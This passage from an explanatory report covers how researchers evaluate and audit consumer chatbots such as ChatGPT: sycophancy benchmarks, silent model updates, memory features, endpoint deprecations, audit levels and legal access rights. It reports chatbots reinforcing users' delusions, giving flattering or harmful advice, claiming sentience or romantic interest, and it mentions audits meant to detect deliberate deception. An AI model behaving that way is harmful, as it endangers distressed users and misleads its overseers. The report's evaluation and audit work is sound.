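The two students' scores agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviors and 0.52 for the positive and negative totals. Some of the disagreement was over which label to use. One student often marked a passage as escalation or harmful advice where the other marked it as delusion reinforcement, but this difference doesn't affect the negative total.

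Agreement was much higher for referral to help (0.68) than for sycophancy (0.21) or harmful advice (0.09). The finding about referrals is therefore more reliable than any small difference in sycophancy, and the harmful-advice scores are hardly usable by themselves.

Some student graders named the models in their notes, so expectations about GPT-4o and GPT-5 could have influenced their scores. GPT-5 also graded every answer, under instructions that didn't identify the model. In all four conditions, it agreed with the students on whether the behavior was mostly positive or mostly negative. GPT-5 might favor its own style, but the students wouldn't share that bias.

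The simulated user, played by Kimi K2, is harder to check. Kirgis and colleagues didn't calibrate it against real conversations, and a user who never ends the conversation gives the assistant more opportunities to do harm. In one conversation, GPT-5 kept recommending help until the user called a crisis line. The user then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital, apparently while still typing, and ChatGPT responded as if this were normal.

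*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) offers a partial check, using the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots declared romantic interest or described themselves as sentient much more often in longer conversations. This supports the decision to test over many turns, but the sample included only people who reported harm. Neither study can show how often ordinary users encounter this behavior.

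### The reversal between August and October

Kirgis and colleagues ran their API tests in early October 2025 and compared the results with Spiral-Bench's own run from mid-August, using the same 14 opening messages and GPT-5 as the grader for both dates. In August, `gpt-5-chat-latest` showed roughly ten times as much negative behavior as positive. In October, the ratio was about the reverse. It was only 2.6 to 1 by the students' grades, so the size of the reversal depends on the grader.

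GPT-4o's API scores barely changed between the two dates, so a change in the test harness or grading is an unlikely explanation, since it would probably have affected both models.

OpenAI had announced an update to the product, although Kirgis and colleagues present the reversal as a silent change. CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions* quotes an early October post in which OpenAI said it was updating GPT-5 Instant to better support people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on October 27, dates the update to October 3 and compares it with the August 15 version. On a test covering delusions, psychosis and mania, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6%.

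This update is the most likely cause of the reversal, because it affected the same model and the same kind of conversation at about the right time. Someone who followed only the API documentation would have missed it, because OpenAI's *Changelog* has no entry for a change to `gpt-5-chat-latest` that autumn.

The change in everyday use was probably smaller. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that the update reduced undesired answers in challenging mental-health conversations by 65% in actual traffic. On its deliberately difficult test, they fell by about 90%. Spiral-Bench's opening messages are also chosen to provoke bad answers.

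The update also complicates the main comparison. Manual conversations take time, so some of the GPT-5 website conversations may have taken place before October 3 or during the rollout, and the API tests after it. If so, part of GPT-5's gap between the website and the API would come from the difference in dates, and one would expect the website to score lower for positive behavior, as it did.

Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that benchmarking models for safety is "practically for naught" when the deployed model can change the next day. The August and October results together showed a large improvement, which OpenAI's own tests later confirmed. Without dates, the two sets of results would have seemed to contradict each other.

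### Why nobody can repeat the study

OpenAI has shut down both endpoints, `chatgpt-4o-latest` on February 17, 2026, and `gpt-5-chat-latest` on July 23, according to its *Deprecations*. The equivalents for GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 had also shut down by August 10. The website models are no longer available either. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and Enterprise customers lost access to GPT-5 on February 19. The GPT-5 version that served as a grader is due to shut down on December 11.

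The paper includes the opening messages (two of them shortened), the instructions to Kimi K2 and the grading criteria, so other researchers can run a similar study on current models. They can't check the original scores by collecting new answers. Dated API versions of GPT-4o are available for now, but they are not the model OpenAI offered as ChatGPT's.

The current counterpart is `chat-latest`, whose name stays the same while OpenAI replaces the model behind it. OpenAI released it on May 5, 2026, and listed further releases or updates on May 28, June 24 and August 6. At that pace, a two-month study would span about two model changes. OpenAI's entries give the dates but don't describe how the model's behavior changed.

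The name's meaning has also changed. In June, it referred to ChatGPT's latest Instant model. By October 7, OpenAI described it as the latest model for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, so it may not match what free users receive. OpenAI promises at least three months' notice before retiring a chat endpoint, but not before updating one.

### Running both sides together

Suppose a negative score through the API is 10 in August and 2 in October, while the website's October score is 3. Comparing the August API score with the October website score would make the website look 7 points better, although it was 1 point worse than the API in October. To avoid this, researchers can run each website conversation and its API counterpart on the same day, in random order, and record the date and time of every answer. The Stanford researchers could submit single questions within seconds of each other,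 but the same afternoon is more realistic for conversations copied by hand.

Researchers also need a small, fixed set of conversations to repeat throughout a study. If the score changes on both the website and the API, the underlying model has probably changed. A change on the website alone suggests a change to the system prompt, routing or another product feature. Each repeat should use the same version of the simulated user, which is easier with an open model like Kimi K2 because researchers can store a copy.

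Repeating all 14 Princeton conversations every week would catch only fairly large changes. If the results varied as much as GPT-5's did through the API, comparing two weekly runs would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.6 points in negative behavior. Adding a few fixed transcripts, for which the API writes only the next answer, would make smaller changes easier to detect because the simulated user couldn't change the direction of the conversation. On the website, a tester can fix only the user's messages because ChatGPT writes new replies each time.

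## Proposals for disclosure and evaluator access

In the earlier loan example, an outsider couldn't tell how much of the 16-point gap between the API and users' accounts came from the users' contexts and how much from a different model version. Researchers have proposed ways to get the missing information from developers, ranging from published descriptions to auditors inside the company.

### What researchers have asked for

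After their 800-user study, Wang, Ho and Koyejo asked developers to explain how personalization works and to give researchers realistic user profiles. The profiles could be anonymized or "synthetic but distributionally similar," meaning invented but with the same mix of characteristics as real users. If the assistant's memory records a chronic illness for 4% of users, about 4% of the profiles should include one. The profiles should also match how often characteristics occur together, since a chronic illness may often appear with money problems.

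Such profiles would replace the random combinations of statements in the study's own simulations. Wang, Ho and Koyejo give the example of an educational model that seems safe for children when tested without memory, but may stop being factual or safe as it builds up a history with a child. To test this, evaluators would need the profiles in the form the product uses, because a list of ages, jobs and hobbies would leave them to guess the product's wording.

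*Caught in the Cascade* (Neumann and Singh, 2025) focuses more on how a product's parts interact. Neumann and Singh write that audits usually examine either the model or the finished application, and miss the "middle layers" between them, such as memory, system prompts and safety filters. In their example, a user tells a mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The memory adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, which activate the chatbot's workplace counseling guidelines. A safety filter then combines these signals and escalates the case as possible burnout, although the user may only have had a bad afternoon.

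Testing each layer separately could miss this. Suppose the chatbot escalates 5% of such messages with neither memory nor guidelines, 8% with memory alone, 10% with the guidelines alone, and 40% with both. These invented numbers give an interaction of

$$I = b_{11} - b_{10} - b_{01} + b_{00} = 40 - 8 - 10 + 5 = 27 \text{ points},$$

where the two subscripts show whether memory and the guidelines are on. Adding the separate effects would predict a rate of only 13%. Neumann and Singh's chatbot is hypothetical, and they don't measure how common such interactions are. But researchers can't measure them in a real product without being able to switch its layers on and off.

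Publishing the model itself wouldn't provide those switches. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) points out that the software around an open model can still be closed. Testing the whole application avoids this problem but doesn't explain the results, so it may be enough for someone deciding whether to rely on ChatGPT but not for someone trying to fix it.

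Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent audits of leading AI companies with secure access to confidential information. They want auditors to guard against "configuration drift," in which an audit becomes outdated or incomplete because the product around the model changes, including its memory and personalization. Most of the proposal is about companies' safety and security as a whole, so product memory would be a small part of an audit, if auditors included it at all.

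The four proposed remedies are a published description of the assistant's memory features with a dated log of changes to them, a record of the context behind each test answer, a special API endpoint that behaves like the product, and supervised access for evaluators inside the company.

### A published description with dated changes

A useful description would go beyond OpenAI's current help articles and release notes. It would include the template for the memory text (with placeholders for personal details), the rule for shortening long conversations, the name of the model that writes summaries, and the date of every change.

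With this information, testers would not have to guess the product's policy. If the developer disclosed that the product keeps only the last 106 turns and adds nothing else, a tester could report the earlier table's figure for that policy, 74%, instead of the full range of 65% to 90%.

The description should also say what share of accounts has each version. Suppose the assistant advises against the loan in 70% of answers with the old memory and 80% with the new one. The average then rises from 74% to 78% as the share of accounts with the new memory grows from 40% to 80%. Without the rollout figures, a researcher might attribute the rise to a new model.

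Anthropic set a partial precedent in 2024, when it began publishing dated versions of the system prompt in its Claude app. This helps researchers reproduce the standing instructions, but because all users share that prompt, it doesn't include what memory adds for an individual user.

Even an excellent description could tell researchers only that the product retrieves up to five relevant passages, not which ones it retrieved for a particular question. They would also have to trust that the description was accurate and complete. Brundage and colleagues consider public transparency insufficient for this reason, and because many important details are legitimately confidential.

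### A record of the assembled context

For each test answer, the developer could give the tester the exact text the model received, the model version, and the settings. The tester could then resend this text through the API, if the API accepted it in the same format.

This would supply the rate missing from the loan example, which is how often the originally tested model version advises against the loan when given users' real contexts. The tester would measure it by sending consenting users' records to that version.

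With 400 records, the example's 78% would have a margin of error of about four points. This is precise enough to show that context matters, but not to establish a four-point difference between model versions. That would take about 1,800 records, or fewer if both versions tend to fail with the same users.

The tester could also delete the memory from each record and run it again. With $c_i$ for user $i$'s full record, $c_i^-$ for the same record without memory, and $m$ for the model version, the average effect of memory is

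$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[b(c_i, m) - b(c_i^-, m)\right].$$

This isolates memory better than switching it off in the app, which may also change how the product searches the web or routes the question. But it measures only the direct effect of the text, because if memory also influenced an earlier reply in the same conversation, that reply would still be in the record.

A record would also help explain failures in tests with planted facts, because it would show whether the model received the fact. If the fact was missing, the tester would need the full contents of memory as well to tell whether the product had failed to store it or failed to retrieve it.

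Developers could restore saved memories to ordinary data exports and add the synthesized memory. Users could then donate both to researchers, who still wouldn't know which parts the model received with a given question.

A record might also be incomplete, for example if the developer left out safety summaries. The tester could check by resending the records to the version the product was running. If the product advises against the loan in 74% of cases but the resent records lead to that advice in only 60%, something is probably missing. Matching rates would be reassuring about the loan question, but they wouldn't rule out an omission that matters only in a conversation about suicide.

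### An endpoint that behaves like the product

A record describes what happened in one account on one day. To run controlled experiments, researchers would need a special endpoint that includes the product's instructions, memory system and routing. They could upload invented past chats, let the product's own software build a memory from them, and ask the same question as many times as necessary. The developer would keep each version available for a fixed period so others could repeat the study.

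The endpoint should accept past chats as well as finished profiles. Uploading a finished profile skips the step in which the product decides what to remember, and FORGETMENOT suggests that many details may get lost in that step. Letting testers set the date would also help, because ChatGPT's background process revises memories as time passes, and studying six months of memory would otherwise take six months.

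Such an endpoint would make several of the earlier studies much easier. To detect small differences, the Princeton researchers would have had to copy thousands of messages by hand. Software could send those messages through the endpoint instead. If the endpoint had separate switches for memory, the system prompt, routing and web search, a tester could run all 16 combinations and measure how the four settings interact.

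The main weakness is that the endpoint might differ from the product. OpenAI has already offered endpoints meant to mirror ChatGPT, and GPT-4o behaved quite differently through one of them than on the website.

Social media research suggests that official research APIs can omit posts that platforms show to users. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) studied the research APIs that TikTok and Meta provide under the EU's Digital Services Act. They recorded more than 4,000 recommended posts using one simulated account on TikTok and one on Instagram, then checked which posts they could retrieve through the APIs. They report that they could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

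The Instagram figure mostly reflects a rule that Meta has since relaxed. About half the posts came from accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers, Meta's former minimum for full access. Meta lowered the minimum to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The 1,000-follower minimum would exclude only 11% of the posts, and the 100-follower minimum only 2.5%. Access improved a lot, but Meta controlled the rule throughout.

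Meta's research API also left out much of the information attached to each post. The browser received 236 data fields for a single Instagram post, while the API provided 100. Some of the missing fields seemed to concern moderation decisions or limits on sharing, though Bekavac and Mayer had to infer this from the field names. An AI developer's endpoint could have similar omissions. If it lacked safety routing or the notes from earlier conversations, it might respond like ChatGPT to a recipe request but differently in the crisis conversations that safety researchers want to study.

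Bekavac and Mayer could measure these gaps only because they had collected the posts independently. An AI endpoint would need the same kind of check. Researchers could create accounts in the ordinary app, upload the same past chats to the endpoint, and compare the answers. Suppose both advise against the loan in about 75% of cases. To have an 80% chance of confirming that the two rates are within five points of each other, researchers would need approximately

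$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}290$$

independent answers from each. Collecting the app's share would take about 26 hours at the Stanford researchers' rate, not counting the time to set up the accounts. The comparison would have to include sensitive conversations, and researchers would need to repeat it after major updates.

Even an endpoint that copied the product perfectly could show only what ChatGPT does with a given memory, not how many users have such a memory. The profiles requested by Wang, Ho and Koyejo would help researchers estimate that number.

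### Supervised access inside the company

Auditors working inside the company could study real users' contexts without taking the data away. They could read the software that selects memories, check which version each account received, and run the same contexts on several models. Only this remedy could provide all the numbers in the loan example for the whole user population, as long as the company still had the old model and contexts.

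How much an audit can establish depends on its depth. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels, with rough cost estimates that they call very uncertain:

| Level | Length | Typical access | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several model versions, with some confidential documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: Moderate | At least several months | Partial access to the systems' inner workings, with internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more |
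| 3: High | Several years | Full access to models, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | Enough access to detect deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

The lowest audit level relies mainly on API access, so it could miss memory for the same reasons as an ordinary API test. At the second level, auditors verify that the systems they examine are the ones in use, which is probably the minimum for a reliable finding about memory. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected the second level to become feasible in the first half of that year, and the third possibly in early 2027.

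They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They want audits to cover risks including addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, both of which memory could plausibly affect. But they let individual audits focus on particular subjects, so a careful audit of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could meet the requirements of its level without testing any accounts with memory.

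The auditors' independence would be important because outsiders couldn't inspect the evidence or repeat the tests, and the public would have to rely on the auditors' conclusions. Company supervision can weaken that independence. *TikTok's Research API* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) reports that TikTok can monitor all the research done in its supervised research environment, and that its employees check larger queries before releasing the results. Brundage and colleagues instead want tests that the audited company can't observe or influence. Otherwise, the company could improve the assistant's answers to the test questions without improving the assistant overall.

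OpenMined has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test software that protects both the company's secrets and the evaluator's tests. So far, the trials have involved only small systems that were not in public use.

### Objections and replies

Privacy is the most serious objection to sharing real users' memories. Removing names isn't enough. Suppose a profile mentions a town of 20,000 people, a job that one person in 1,000 has, and an illness that affects one in 500. If these are independent, the expected number of matching people is

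$$20{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{500} = 0.04.$$

Someone who finds a match has therefore almost certainly found the right person. Synthetic profiles avoid this problem if the developer makes sure they don't reproduce rare combinations from real users. But excluding those combinations makes the profiles less suitable for studying unusual cases, such as a user whose past chats contain signs of psychosis.

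Asking users for consent solves only part of the problem, because memories also contain information about other people. The man in the loan example can agree to share his own finances, but his brother-in-law hasn't agreed to share the restaurant's debts. Supervised access to such memories is safer than giving evaluators copies. Invented accounts contain no real people's information, so they are a good place for developers to start.

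Developers may also want to protect the design of their memory systems from competitors. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with auditors and potential buyers under strict conditions. A company considering a merger, for example, may let a separate team examine confidential files in an isolated environment. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason.

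A developer could also compromise by encrypting the records, as OpenAI's API already does with its conversation summaries. A tester could then resend the context to different models without learning how the memory works. If the developer encrypted the memory separately from the rest of the context, the tester could also remove it and measure its effect. Nobody outside the company could check what the memory contained, so the tests could show that memory makes an assistant more flattering, for example, but not why.

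Neumann and Singh raise the concern that exposing safety measures might make them easier to attack. This concern applies most clearly to safety summaries and is a weaker reason to hide ordinary memory, because users have already extracted much of ChatGPT's memory text by asking for it. Developers could publish the rules for ordinary memory and show the safety rules only to vetted evaluators.

Keeping a copy of each context for test accounts should be fairly cheap, because the product already assembles one for every answer. At roughly four bytes per token, a 32,000-token context takes up about 128 kilobytes, and a million of them would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Access controls and privacy reviews would probably cost more than the storage. An endpoint with fixed versions is much more expensive, because the developer has to keep old models and old memory software running together. Keeping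 versions for six months rather than indefinitely would limit the cost, but researchers would have less time to check one another's work.

Rapid change also makes auditing difficult, since an audit that takes four months may describe a memory system the developer has already replaced. Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the audit schedule to the pace of change, with reviews once or twice a year for matters that change slowly and continuous automated monitoring of the product's configuration. Audit conclusions would lapse once their assumptions no longer held.

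Testers could monitor memory features by asking a fixed set of test accounts the same questions every day. At the usual 5% significance level, daily tests would produce about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter threshold of 0.1% would reduce this to one every two or three years, but would miss more small changes unless testers used more accounts. The developer's record of changes would help testers distinguish real updates from false alarms.

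### Permission and legal powers

Independent checks depend on researchers being allowed to test the ordinary product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues warn that platforms' terms of service may restrict browser automation, which could create practical or legal problems for anyone repeating their Stanford study. They released their software with guidance to limit queries and comply with the applicable terms. Researchers who follow this guidance may therefore be unable to use the software on some products.

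Bekavac and Mayer faced a similar conflict. TikTok's research terms prohibit collecting content outside its official tools, and both TikTok and Meta restrict combining research data with data from elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer had to do both to measure what the research APIs left out. They went ahead because they considered independent verification essential, and they recommend that the law explicitly permit researchers to collect public data themselves.

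Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors" to protect researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices. For studies of memory, this protection would need to cover multiple test accounts and automated messages, and prevent developers from banning accounts solely for taking part in an approved study. It would let researchers check whether an endpoint or a published description matched the product, though it wouldn't reveal anything about the assembled context.

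In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators inside the companies could in principle examine product memory, but whether they do will depend on the terms of their access. Those who focus on the dangerous capabilities of new models might never need a consumer account.

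Legal powers can go further than voluntary commitments. Article 92 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. But the article covers models, so an evaluation could leave out the memory features of products built on them. Article 75 gives the Commission's AI Office supervisory powers over whole products, such as ChatGPT, when the same company built both the product and the underlying model. The AI Office can use these powers to check compliance with the Act, but the Act has no specific rules on how memory may affect an assistant's answers. Neither article gives researchers a right to demand access.

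The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to access data from large online platforms, but the provision that Bekavac and Mayer studied covers only publicly accessible data. Extending it to chatbots wouldn't give researchers access to memory, which is private. Their study also suggests that a legal right may not be enough without enforcement. The European Commission fined X 120 million euros for failing to give researchers sufficient access, and reached preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta had also broken the rules.
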